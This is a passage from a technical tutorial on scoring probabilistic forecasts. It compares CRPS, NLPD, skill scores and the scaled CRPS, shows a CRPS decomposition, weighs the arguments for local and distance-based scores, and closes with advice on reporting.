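A common remedy is the skill score, which compares a forecaster's score with that of a reference forecast such as climatology. When lower scores are better, the usual form is 1 − S/S_ref, where S is the forecaster's average score and S_ref is the reference's. Calculating it once for a whole archive can't change a CRPS ranking, because it divides every forecaster's average by the same number. To reduce the weight of large quantities, the scorer has to divide scores by the reference's within each task or case before averaging.

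Bolin and Wallin warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when they are based on a proper score. Suppose the outcomes and the reference forecast both follow a standard normal distribution, and the scorer divides each CRPS by the reference's CRPS for the same outcome. The reference's CRPS is 0.23 when the outcome is 0 and 1.45 when it is 2, so the division gives an outcome of 0 about six times as much weight as an outcome of 2. The forecast with the best expected ratio then has a standard deviation of 0.69 instead of 1.

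The score stays proper if the scorer fixes the divisors before seeing the outcomes, for example by using the typical size of past errors in each state. Dividing by 100 for the large state and by 1 for the small one gives A an excess of 0.046 and B an excess of 0.008, so the scaled CRPS ranks B ahead of A, as the NLPD does.

Taking logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes has a similar effect when the spread is roughly proportional to the size of the quantity. If the two states average 1,000 and 10 deaths, the logarithms of both counts have a standard deviation of about 0.1. The CRPS of the logarithms is still proper, because a forecast of a positive quantity implies exactly one forecast of its logarithm.

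*A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) follows a published recommendation to score epidemic forecasts in this way. Models often produce extreme overestimates during exponential growth, and taking logarithms limits their influence on the average score. For positive quantities, taking logarithms also has the same effect as the 1/|z| weighting of thresholds described earlier, so doubling all the values of a correct forecast worsens the score as much as halving them.

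A drawback of transforming the variable is that it can change which forecast scores better. For example, wind power grows roughly with the cube of wind speed. If the wind turns out to be 10 m/s, a point forecast of 12.5 m/s has a smaller error than a forecast of 7 m/s. After cubing, the errors are 953 and 657, so the forecast of 7 m/s has the smaller error. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) gives an example of this reversal for the CRPS and proves that it can't happen with the ordinary logarithmic score. Any smooth transformation multiplies both forecasts' densities at the outcome by the same factor, so the difference between their logarithms stays the same.

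This protection doesn't extend to the Gaussian-fit NLPD, because the scorer fits a new normal curve to the transformed members. Two ensembles with the same mean and variance always get the same score before the transformation but usually get different scores afterwards. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so scorers can add a constant to every count first, but the constant affects how much the small counts matter.

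### The scaled CRPS

Bolin and Wallin's own remedy is a new score, which uses the same two average distances as the CRPS. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, it is

scaled CRPS = E|X − y| / D + ½ ln D, where D = E|X − X′|

The first term measures the distance to the outcome relative to the forecast's spread, and the second penalises spread. For members at 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 °C and an outcome of 21 °C, the average distance to the outcome is 1.4 and D is 1.6, so the score is 0.875 + 0.235 = 1.11. Multiplying every member and outcome by ten would add 1.15 to every forecast's score and leave the differences between scores unchanged.

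The scaled CRPS resembles the NLPD, which also divides an error by a measure of width and adds a logarithm. Bolin and Wallin show that replacing the distances in their formula with squared distances gives the Dawid–Sebastiani score, up to a constant. But the scaled CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, and it grows linearly as the outcome moves far from the forecast.

The table applies the remedies to the two states.

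| Score | Excess, team A | Excess, team B |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| CRPS divided by the outcomes' standard deviation | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| CRPS of the logarithms (approximate) | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Scaled CRPS | 0.235 | 0.017 |
| NLPD | 0.81 | 0.04 |

Switching to the scaled CRPS also changes the penalty for wrong spreads, making it heavier for forecasts that are too narrow than for those that are too wide, as with the NLPD. For normal forecasts with the right mean, the excess is 0.235 at half the correct spread and 0.137 at double. Dividing the CRPS by a fixed constant instead removes the effect of size but keeps the CRPS's treatment of spread.

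The scaled CRPS also has a milder version of the NLPD's trouble with members that nearly agree. For members at 20, 20, 20, 20 and 20.1 °C and an outcome of 21 °C, D is 0.032 and the score is 28.9, compared with 237.9 for the NLPD and 0.96 for the CRPS. If all the members are equal, D is zero and the score is undefined, so it can't compare an ensemble with a point forecast. Bolin and Wallin suggest adding a constant γ, which gives

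(E|X − y| − D) / (D + γ) + ½ ln(D + γ)

This version is still proper, unlike an NLPD with a constant added to the variance. Bolin and Wallin leave the choice of γ to future research. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) extends their idea to forecasts of extreme events.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

When the CRPS and the NLPD rank two forecasters differently, a modeller should first compare the forecasters' scores on each case. If removing a handful of cases reverses the NLPD ranking, the cause is probably a few ensembles with nearly identical members or a few extreme outcomes.

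Otherwise, it helps to group cases with similar predicted spread and compare the average scores in each group. In the two-state example, both scores rank the same forecaster first within each state and the rankings differ only in the total, so the cause is how the scores weight the states. If the rankings differ within a group of similar cases, the cause is more likely to be the spread or shape of the forecasts.

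Checking individual cases is useful even when the scores agree. In one of Bolin and Wallin's examples, two models each predict two quantities, whose observed values are 0 and 0.5. Model 1's forecasts are normal with means 0 and 5 and standard deviations 0.01 and 0.8. Model 2's are normal with means 0 and 4.9 and standard deviations 0.1 and 0.85.

| | CRPS, model 1 | CRPS, model 2 | NLPD, model 1 | NLPD, model 2 |
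|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quantity | 0.002 | 0.02 | −3.69 | −1.38 |
| Second quantity | 4.05 | 3.92 | 16.5 | 14.15 |
| Average | 2.02 | 1.97 | 6.42 | 6.38 |

Model 2 has the better average on both scores, but for different reasons. The first quantity barely affects the CRPS because its values are so small. In the NLPD, model 1 does much better than model 2 on the first quantity, but it loses slightly more than that advantage on the second, which it misses by more than five standard deviations. Under the scaled CRPS, model 1 scores better, at 1.70 to 2.09. Bolin and Wallin consider this the sensible result because model 1 is clearly more accurate for the first quantity and both models are similarly wrong about the second.

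A rank histogram, which counts where the outcomes fall among the members, can show whether a forecaster's spread is too wide or too narrow. For five normal members with the correct distribution, a third of the outcomes should fall outside the members' range. With half the correct spread, this share rises to about 58%, and with double the correct spread it falls to about 15%. If the CRPS winner has too many outcomes at the edges of its histogram and the NLPD winner has too many in the middle, the scores' unequal penalties for too little and too much spread probably explain the disagreement. Opposite faults can cancel in a single histogram, so a separate one for each group of cases is better.

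### Splitting the mean CRPS into three parts

A forecaster can have a good CRPS because the forecasts are well calibrated or because they separate different situations well. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2024), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, separate these contributions with the formula

mean CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the mean CRPS of a constant forecast that always issues the full set of observed outcomes as its ensemble, so it is the same for every forecaster. To find the other two parts, the method recalibrates the forecasts, replacing each one with a distribution that better matches what happened when the forecaster issued it. Miscalibration is how much this lowers the mean CRPS. Discrimination is how much lower the mean CRPS of the recalibrated forecasts is than that of the constant forecast.

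Suppose a forecaster issues a point forecast of 14 °C on two cool days and 18 °C on two warm days. The outcomes are 10 and 12 °C on the cool days and 20 and 22 °C on the warm days, so the errors are 4, 2, 2 and 4 and the mean CRPS is 3. Climatology, the constant forecast with members 10, 12, 20 and 22 °C, scores 2.75. The forecaster therefore scores worse than climatology despite separating the cool days from the warm ones perfectly. Recalibration replaces 14 with the pair 10 and 12, and 18 with the pair 20 and 22, which lowers the mean CRPS to 0.5. Miscalibration is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and discrimination is 2.75 − 0.5 = 2.25. The original score is miscalibration minus discrimination plus the climatology score, or 2.5 − 2.25 + 2.75 = 3.

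Real forecasts are rarely identical on different days, so grouping identical forecasts usually leaves one outcome per group. The recalibrated forecast is then the outcome itself, and the original forecast's whole CRPS counts as miscalibration. Arnold and his co-authors avoid this by requiring the recalibrated forecasts to keep the order of the originals. If forecast A's probability of exceeding each threshold is at least as high as forecast B's, the same must hold after recalibration. They choose the set of distributions that minimizes the mean CRPS subject to this rule.

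For ECMWF's 52-member, one-day-ahead forecasts of daily rainfall at Frankfurt Airport, the mean CRPS was 0.75 mm and the uncertainty was 1.21 mm. The newer method gives a miscalibration of 0.34 mm, which implies a discrimination of 0.80 mm. Hersbach's older method, which is closely related to the rank histogram, gives a miscalibration of only 0.08 mm. Its discrimination term can be negative, which makes it hard to interpret. But the newer method fits the recalibrated forecasts to the outcomes under test, so some of the miscalibration it measures may be due to chance.

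Arnold and colleagues also compared the raw rainfall ensemble with five corrected versions in Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich, testing them on 2015 and 2016. The raw ensemble discriminated very well but was poorly calibrated. Corrections that assumed a fixed shape for the distribution kept more of its discrimination, while more flexible ones were better calibrated. In a similar comparison of seven methods for neural networks on eight datasets, Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random parts switched off, discriminated well but was poorly calibrated.

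An overconfident forecaster with high discrimination can beat a cautious rival on the CRPS but lose on the NLPD, which penalizes overconfident misses much more heavily. If the decomposition shows high discrimination and high miscalibration, recalibrating the forecasts may remove the disagreement between the scores. The miscalibration term doesn't show whether a forecast is too wide, too narrow or biased, so a modeller still needs the rank histogram.

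Two normal forecasts with different standard deviations cannot be ordered at every threshold, because their distribution functions cross. The method therefore leaves out the far tails, which changes the mean CRPS by less than 0.1% and makes about 90% or more of the pairs comparable in the neural network datasets. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of cases, and Arnold and his co-authors recommend the method for fewer than about 100,000 cases.

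They also note that the method fails for the logarithmic score, because the recalibrated forecasts are step functions without a density. For the Gaussian-fit NLPD, a modeller can check the spread more simply by computing M, the average of (y − x̄)²/s² over all cases. For a large ensemble with the right mean, M is 1 if the spread is correct and 4 if it is half the correct value. Multiplying every ensemble's spread by √M gives the best average NLPD possible with a single multiplier, an improvement of ½(M − 1 − ln M) nats, or 0.81 nats when M is 4. Small ensembles need an adjustment, since five members drawn from the correct normal distribution give an average M of 2.4.

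## Which score suits which purpose?

When the CRPS and the NLPD rank two forecasters differently, a modeller who knows why still has to choose a score. Much of the debate is about whether a score should be local, like the logarithmic score, and depend only on the probability or density the forecast gave to the outcome, or, like the CRPS, should also depend on how far the forecast values were from the outcome.

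### The case for a local score

Bröcker and Smith find it reasonable at first sight that two forecasters who both gave a 20% chance to what happened should get the same score, however they divided the other 80%. They add that a modeller may still want to penalise, say, an implausibly jagged density.

Locality leaves almost no choice of score. Bernardo proved in 1979 that every smooth, proper and local score for a continuous quantity is the logarithmic score, apart from a constant multiplier and an added constant. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a short list of possible outcomes. Let outcome i have true probability qᵢ and forecast probability pᵢ, and let the penalty be s(pᵢ) if it happens. The expected penalty is Σ qᵢ s(pᵢ). At the best forecast, moving a little probability from one outcome to another brings no gain, so qᵢ s′(pᵢ) must be equal for all outcomes. If the score is proper,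 the best forecast has pᵢ = qᵢ, so q s′(q) must be equal for all of them too. With three or more outcomes, this can hold for every set of probabilities only if q s′(q) is a constant, which gives

s(q) = −c ln q + d

The argument fails with two outcomes because each probability determines the other. This is why the Brier score for rain or no rain can also be written as a function of the probability given to what happened. Waghmare and Ziegel give a proof for densities. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* shows that the result for a list of outcomes holds without assuming smoothness.

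Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, derives the logarithmic score from the requirements of additivity, locality and strict propriety. Additivity means that each new forecast adds its own score to the total, so every forecast affects the total in the same way (*A categorical characterization of relative entropy on standard Borel spaces*, 2017). The CRPS is strictly proper, and its total over an archive is additive, so it fails only the locality requirement. This argument is therefore no reason to give up the CRPS unless one accepts locality.

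The logarithmic score can be read as a betting return, as in the earlier argument against dropping the worst cases. Roulston, in *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. “ignorance”*, makes the rival forecaster a casino that sets fair odds. If the casino gives rain a 50% chance, it doubles any stake on the right result. A gambler who believes the chance is 70% stakes 70% of their money on rain and the rest on dry weather, and ends with 1.4 times their money if it rains and 0.6 times if it doesn't. If the chance really is 70%, the average growth is 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6 = 0.08 nats per bet, so the money doubles about every eight bets. This growth rate equals the difference between the expected logarithmic scores, 0.69 for the casino and 0.61 for the gambler.

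The other reading comes from data compression. Bob has to tell Alice, who has the forecast, what the weather was. If they use the most efficient code for that forecast, Bob needs about 3 bits to report an outcome the forecast gave a 1-in-8 chance, and 1 bit for one it gave an even chance. The score is therefore the information Alice still lacks after seeing the forecast. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts using information theory* (Roulston and Smith, 2002) proposed it as a measure of weather forecasts on these grounds and called it ignorance. I. J. Good introduced the score in 1952 and, according to Bröcker and Smith, suggested that the Met Office's funding should vary with it.

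### How much of this case applies to a fitted normal curve

The betting and compression interpretations apply to the probabilities that someone would bet on, so they hold for the Gaussian-fit NLPD only if the forecaster issues the fitted normal curve as the forecast.

A gambler with one ensemble can win money against odds set with another, even when both ensembles have the same NLPD. Suppose again that the outcome is −1 or +1 with equal chance. An ensemble split evenly between −1 and +1 and an ensemble drawn from a standard normal distribution both have an NLPD of 1.42 nats. If a casino uses the normal ensemble to set fair odds on three ranges, below −0.5 (31%), from −0.5 to 0.5 (38%) and above 0.5 (31%), a gambler with the split ensemble can put half their money on each outer range and multiply it by 0.5/0.309 = 1.62 every time.

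The Gaussian-fit NLPD isn't local as a score of the members either, so Bernardo's theorem gives it no special status. With members of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 °C and an outcome of 21 °C, moving the highest member to 30 °C raises the NLPD from 1.58 to 2.50 nats because it widens the fitted curve, even though the other four members are unchanged. The CRPS also rises, from 0.60 to 0.92 °C.

### The case for counting distance

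Selten objected that the logarithmic score treats small differences between small probabilities as very important. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* quotes him as saying that, under this score, it is "an unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something extremely improbable that then happens. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it one chance in a billion scores 6.9 nats worse than one who gave it one in a million. The gap is the same between forecasts of 0.05% and 50%, although few people would act differently on the two tiny probabilities. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) counts the infinite penalty for giving zero probability to an event that happens as a disadvantage when training people to forecast.

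The argument for the CRPS is that it measures the cost of decisions. Suppose a town decides each evening whether to grit its roads. Frost on untreated roads costs 1 unit, and gritting costs c, which is between 0 and 1. The town should grit if the forecast probability of frost, p, is above c. Because c differs between towns, we can take the money that a perfect forecast would have saved each town and average it over towns whose c is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

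- If frost comes, towns with c above p have left their roads untreated and lose 1 − c more than they had to. The average over all towns is (1 − p)²/2.
- If there is no frost, towns with c below p have wasted c. The average is p²/2.

Either way, the average waste is half the Brier score. The CRPS adds up the Brier score over every temperature at which someone might have to act, so it is twice the average waste added up over those temperatures. For the original five members and an outcome of 21 °C, the total waste is 0.3 and the CRPS is 0.6.

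If each town has weight 1/(c(1 − c)) in the same calculation, the average waste becomes the logarithmic score of a yes-or-no forecast, which is −ln p when frost comes and −ln(1 − p) when it doesn't. A town where gritting costs a thousandth of the possible loss then counts about 250 times as much as one where it costs half. For a single event, then, Selten's objection amounts to the view that users with such extreme costs shouldn't dominate the score.

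*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* argues that an evaluator who knows the users' costs can calculate their losses directly and needs no general score. If the costs are unknown, weighting all costs and thresholds equally is itself an assumption. The paper also reports a compromise from Bernardo and Smith's textbook *Bayesian Theory*, which recommends a local score for pure inference and allows others for practical decisions.

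### Does the CRPS reward a near miss?

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* also disputes that the CRPS gives credit for putting probability near the outcome. Its example compares two forecasts with the same two-humped shape but different centres. The table gives an ensemble version, with an outcome of 20 °C. In the last row, each member is dressed with a normal curve of standard deviation 1 °C.

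| Score | Members 14, 15, 16, 24, 25, 26 | Members 19, 20, 21, 29, 30, 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical CRPS (°C) | 2.28 | 2.61 |
| Gaussian-fit NLPD (nats) | 2.63 | 3.04 |
| Logarithmic score after kernel dressing (nats) | 10.0 | 1.9 |

No member of the first ensemble is within three degrees of the outcome, while half the members of the second are within one degree. The CRPS is still better for the first ensemble because the outcome is at its median. The paper uses this as an argument for the logarithmic score, but the Gaussian-fit NLPD is also better for the first ensemble. The logarithmic score is better for the second only when it is computed from a density that follows the individual members.

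The CRPS does reward closeness in a narrower sense. The empirical CRPS always falls when one member moves towards the outcome without passing it, because the gap between the two distribution functions shrinks at every threshold the member crosses. The Gaussian-fit NLPD can rise after such a move. For an outcome of 26 °C, moving the lowest of the original five members from 18 to 19 °C lowers the CRPS from 5.20 to 5.16 °C but raises the NLPD from 8.58 to 11.08 nats, because the fitted variance falls.

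When a forecast narrowly misses because the measurement is imperfect, Bröcker and Smith would keep a local score and include the instrument's error in the forecast, so that the near miss gets some credit.

### Is the CRPS too lenient?

The opposite criticism is that the CRPS penalises forecasts too lightly when they gave the outcome almost no probability. Suppose a quantity follows a standard normal distribution 99% of the time and a normal distribution centred at 6 the other 1%. One forecaster knows this, and another always forecasts the standard normal. The table shows how much leaving out the 1% worsens the score on average. The last column gives the error in spread that would worsen it equally if the outcomes were normal.

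| Score | Excess from leaving out the 1% risk | Equivalent excess spread |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.0005 | 6% |
| Gaussian-fit NLPD | 0.028 nats | 19% |
| Logarithmic score of the issued density | 0.124 nats | 49% |

The CRPS penalises ignoring the risk about as much as a barely noticeable error in spread. The logarithmic score of the full density penalises ignoring it heavily. Scoring a Gaussian fit instead removes more than three-quarters of that penalty, because the fitted curve can represent the risk only by being wider.

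Supporters of the CRPS usually reply that the thresholds that matter can be given more weight. Those who prefer the logarithmic score answer the charge that it is too harsh by saying that forecasters shouldn't issue zero probabilities. Roulston and Smith advise replacing zeros with small probabilities that reflect the uncertainty of the forecast. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* compares issuing a zero probability to an insurer giving away cover against a disaster it considers impossible. This argument is convincing for a forecaster who issues a density, but less so for a raw ensemble.

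### What forecasters use

In meteorology, the CRPS is the most popular score for real-valued quantities, according to Waghmare and Ziegel's 2025 review. They say this is mostly because weather centres issue ensembles, the CRPS can be computed without a density, and it equals the absolute error for a point forecast. Forecasters of wind and solar power, electricity demand and energy prices also use it widely, and increasingly fit their models by minimising it.

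Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, list the CRPS, interval scores and the calibration-based scores of the Classical Model, a method for weighting experts, among those that evaluators applied to Covid-19 forecasts. These scores suit the US hub's format, because teams submitted quantiles and a logarithmic score needs a density. Among public forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel.

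Machine-learning researchers more often report a likelihood. *Distribution-Free Data Uncertainty for Neural Network Regression* (Kelen, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard set of regression benchmarks on which many papers report the root mean squared error and the NLPD, often for models that output a normal distribution. Such models are trained by minimising the NLPD, so it is readily available. Large comparisons of models for tabular data still mostly score point predictions. Landsgesell and colleagues object that benchmarks such as TabArena and TALENT therefore ignore most of what newer models predict, and propose using proper scores instead.

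In machine learning, an ensemble can also be a set of models that each predict a whole distribution. In Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, each member is a neural network that outputs a mean and a variance. The variance of a normal curve fitted to such an ensemble is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. If five networks predict means of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 °C, each with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the variance of the combined forecast is 1 + 2 = 3 °C². The variance of the means is calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by 5, not 4, because the five networks are the whole mixture. Scoring only the five means would leave out each network's own predicted uncertainty.

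### Matching scores to purposes

| Purpose | Suitable score | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a raw ensemble with point forecasts | Empirical CRPS | Small ensembles pay a penalty for their size |
| Rare, costly events | Threshold-weighted CRPS, with the logarithmic score of the issued density if there is one | A normal fit hides most of the tail |
| Training a model that outputs a normal curve | NLPD, or CRPS if some data may be faulty | Disagreement suggests the wrong shape |
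| Training a model that outputs samples | Fair or almost fair CRPS | The members must be independent |
| Pooling quantities in different units | Differences in NLPD, or CRPS with divisors fixed in advance | A few near-identical ensembles can dominate the NLPD |
| Fewer than about ten members | Fair CRPS | It suits sampled members, not hand-picked ones |
| Weighing rival models by their likelihood | Logarithmic score of the issued density | The Gaussian fit qualifies only if the models issue normal curves |

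For rare events, the threshold-weighted CRPS counts only the thresholds that matter to the user. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a simple way to calculate it by transforming the members and the outcome before scoring them. If only temperatures above 21 °C matter, every value below 21 becomes 21. For members of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 °C and an outcome of 23 °C, the members become 21, 21, 21, 21 and 22, and the score is 1.8 − 0.16 = 1.64 °C. In the example with the 1% risk, counting only thresholds above 3 raises the penalty for omitting that risk from 0.08% of the expected CRPS to 0.8%. The share is still small, so detecting it takes an archive with many cases.

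Evaluators shouldn't score only the days when something extreme happened, because a forecaster who always predicts a heatwave looks excellent on heatwave days. An average score also can't be used to determine how heavy a tail is. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, for any distribution, there is another with a different kind of tail whose expected score is as close as one likes to the first's.

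For training, the main question is whether the model outputs a density or samples. Maximum likelihood uses the data more efficiently when the assumed shape is right, but it needs a density. Kelen and colleagues train networks that generate samples instead. They want their networks to tell a steady 10 mm of rain from a 10% chance of a deadly 100 mm storm, two forecasts with the same mean. Their loss is the fair CRPS, in a sorted form like the one for the empirical CRPS:

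fair CRPS = (2/(m(m − 1))) Σᵢ (x₍ᵢ₎ − y) ((m − 1) · 1{y < x₍ᵢ₎} − i + 1)

For the original five members and an outcome of 21 °C, the terms are 0, 2, 2, 0 and 0, and 4 × 2/20 gives the 0.4 °C found earlier. Kelen and colleagues say the empirical version would make a model underconfident, but this must be a mistake, since they also say it leads to too little variance. Landsgesell and colleagues suggest treating the training score as a setting to tune and choosing the evaluation score based on the decisions that depend on the forecast.

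Pooling scores is hardest when the quantities have different units, because adding their CRPS values is meaningless. Nane and Cooke analysed 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies from many fields, where one question might be in metres and the next in micrograms per cubic metre. They therefore introduced a version of CRPS that doesn't depend on scale. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, the questions explained 55% of the variance in where the true values fell within the experts' distributions, and the experts explained less than 2%. Experts being compared should therefore answer the same questions.

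Neither score replaces a calibration check. In an example from Nane and Cooke, two experts each give 1,000 forecasts of rain, with 100 forecasts at each of ten probabilities from 5% to 95%. For the first expert, rain falls exactly as often as stated. For the second, it falls on 1% of the days in each of the five lower groups and 99% in each of the five higher ones. The second expert gets the better Brier score (0.18 against 0.34, in a version that is twice the usual score) and the better logarithmic score (0.32 against 0.50). Nane and Cooke take this as a warning about such scores, but the result is also fair, because the second expert separates wet days from dry ones almost perfectly and someone could correct the stated probabilities. An evaluator who needs probabilities that can be trusted without correction should report calibration separately.

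### What to report

Two people can score the same forecasts with the "CRPS" or the "NLPD" and get different numbers, because each name covers several formulas. A report should therefore state:

- **The estimator.** Say whether the CRPS is empirical, fair, almost fair (with its α) or the CRPS of a fitted curve, and whether the logarithmic score uses a normal fit, kernel dressing or the model's own density.
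- **The ensemble size.** Give it for every system, along with any adjustment to a common size, and say whether the members are independent draws.
- **The variance divisor.** State m or m − 1, and for members that are themselves distributions, whether the fit includes their own variances.
- **Any floor, cap or blend.** Give its value in the outcome's unit, how the modeller chose it and how many cases it changed.
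- **The averaging.** Say which cases count, what happened to missing forecasts, what weights or transformations the average uses, and whether it divides by a reference forecast's score within each case or only at the end.

The units, the base of the logarithm and the direction of the score belong there too. A short statement covers most of this: "We report empirical CRPS in °C and Gaussian-fit NLPD in nats; lower is better for both. Each ensemble has 10 members. We computed the variance with a divisor of 9 and floored the standard deviation at 0.2 °C, which affected 14 of 3,650 cases. Scores are unweighted means over the days that both systems forecast."
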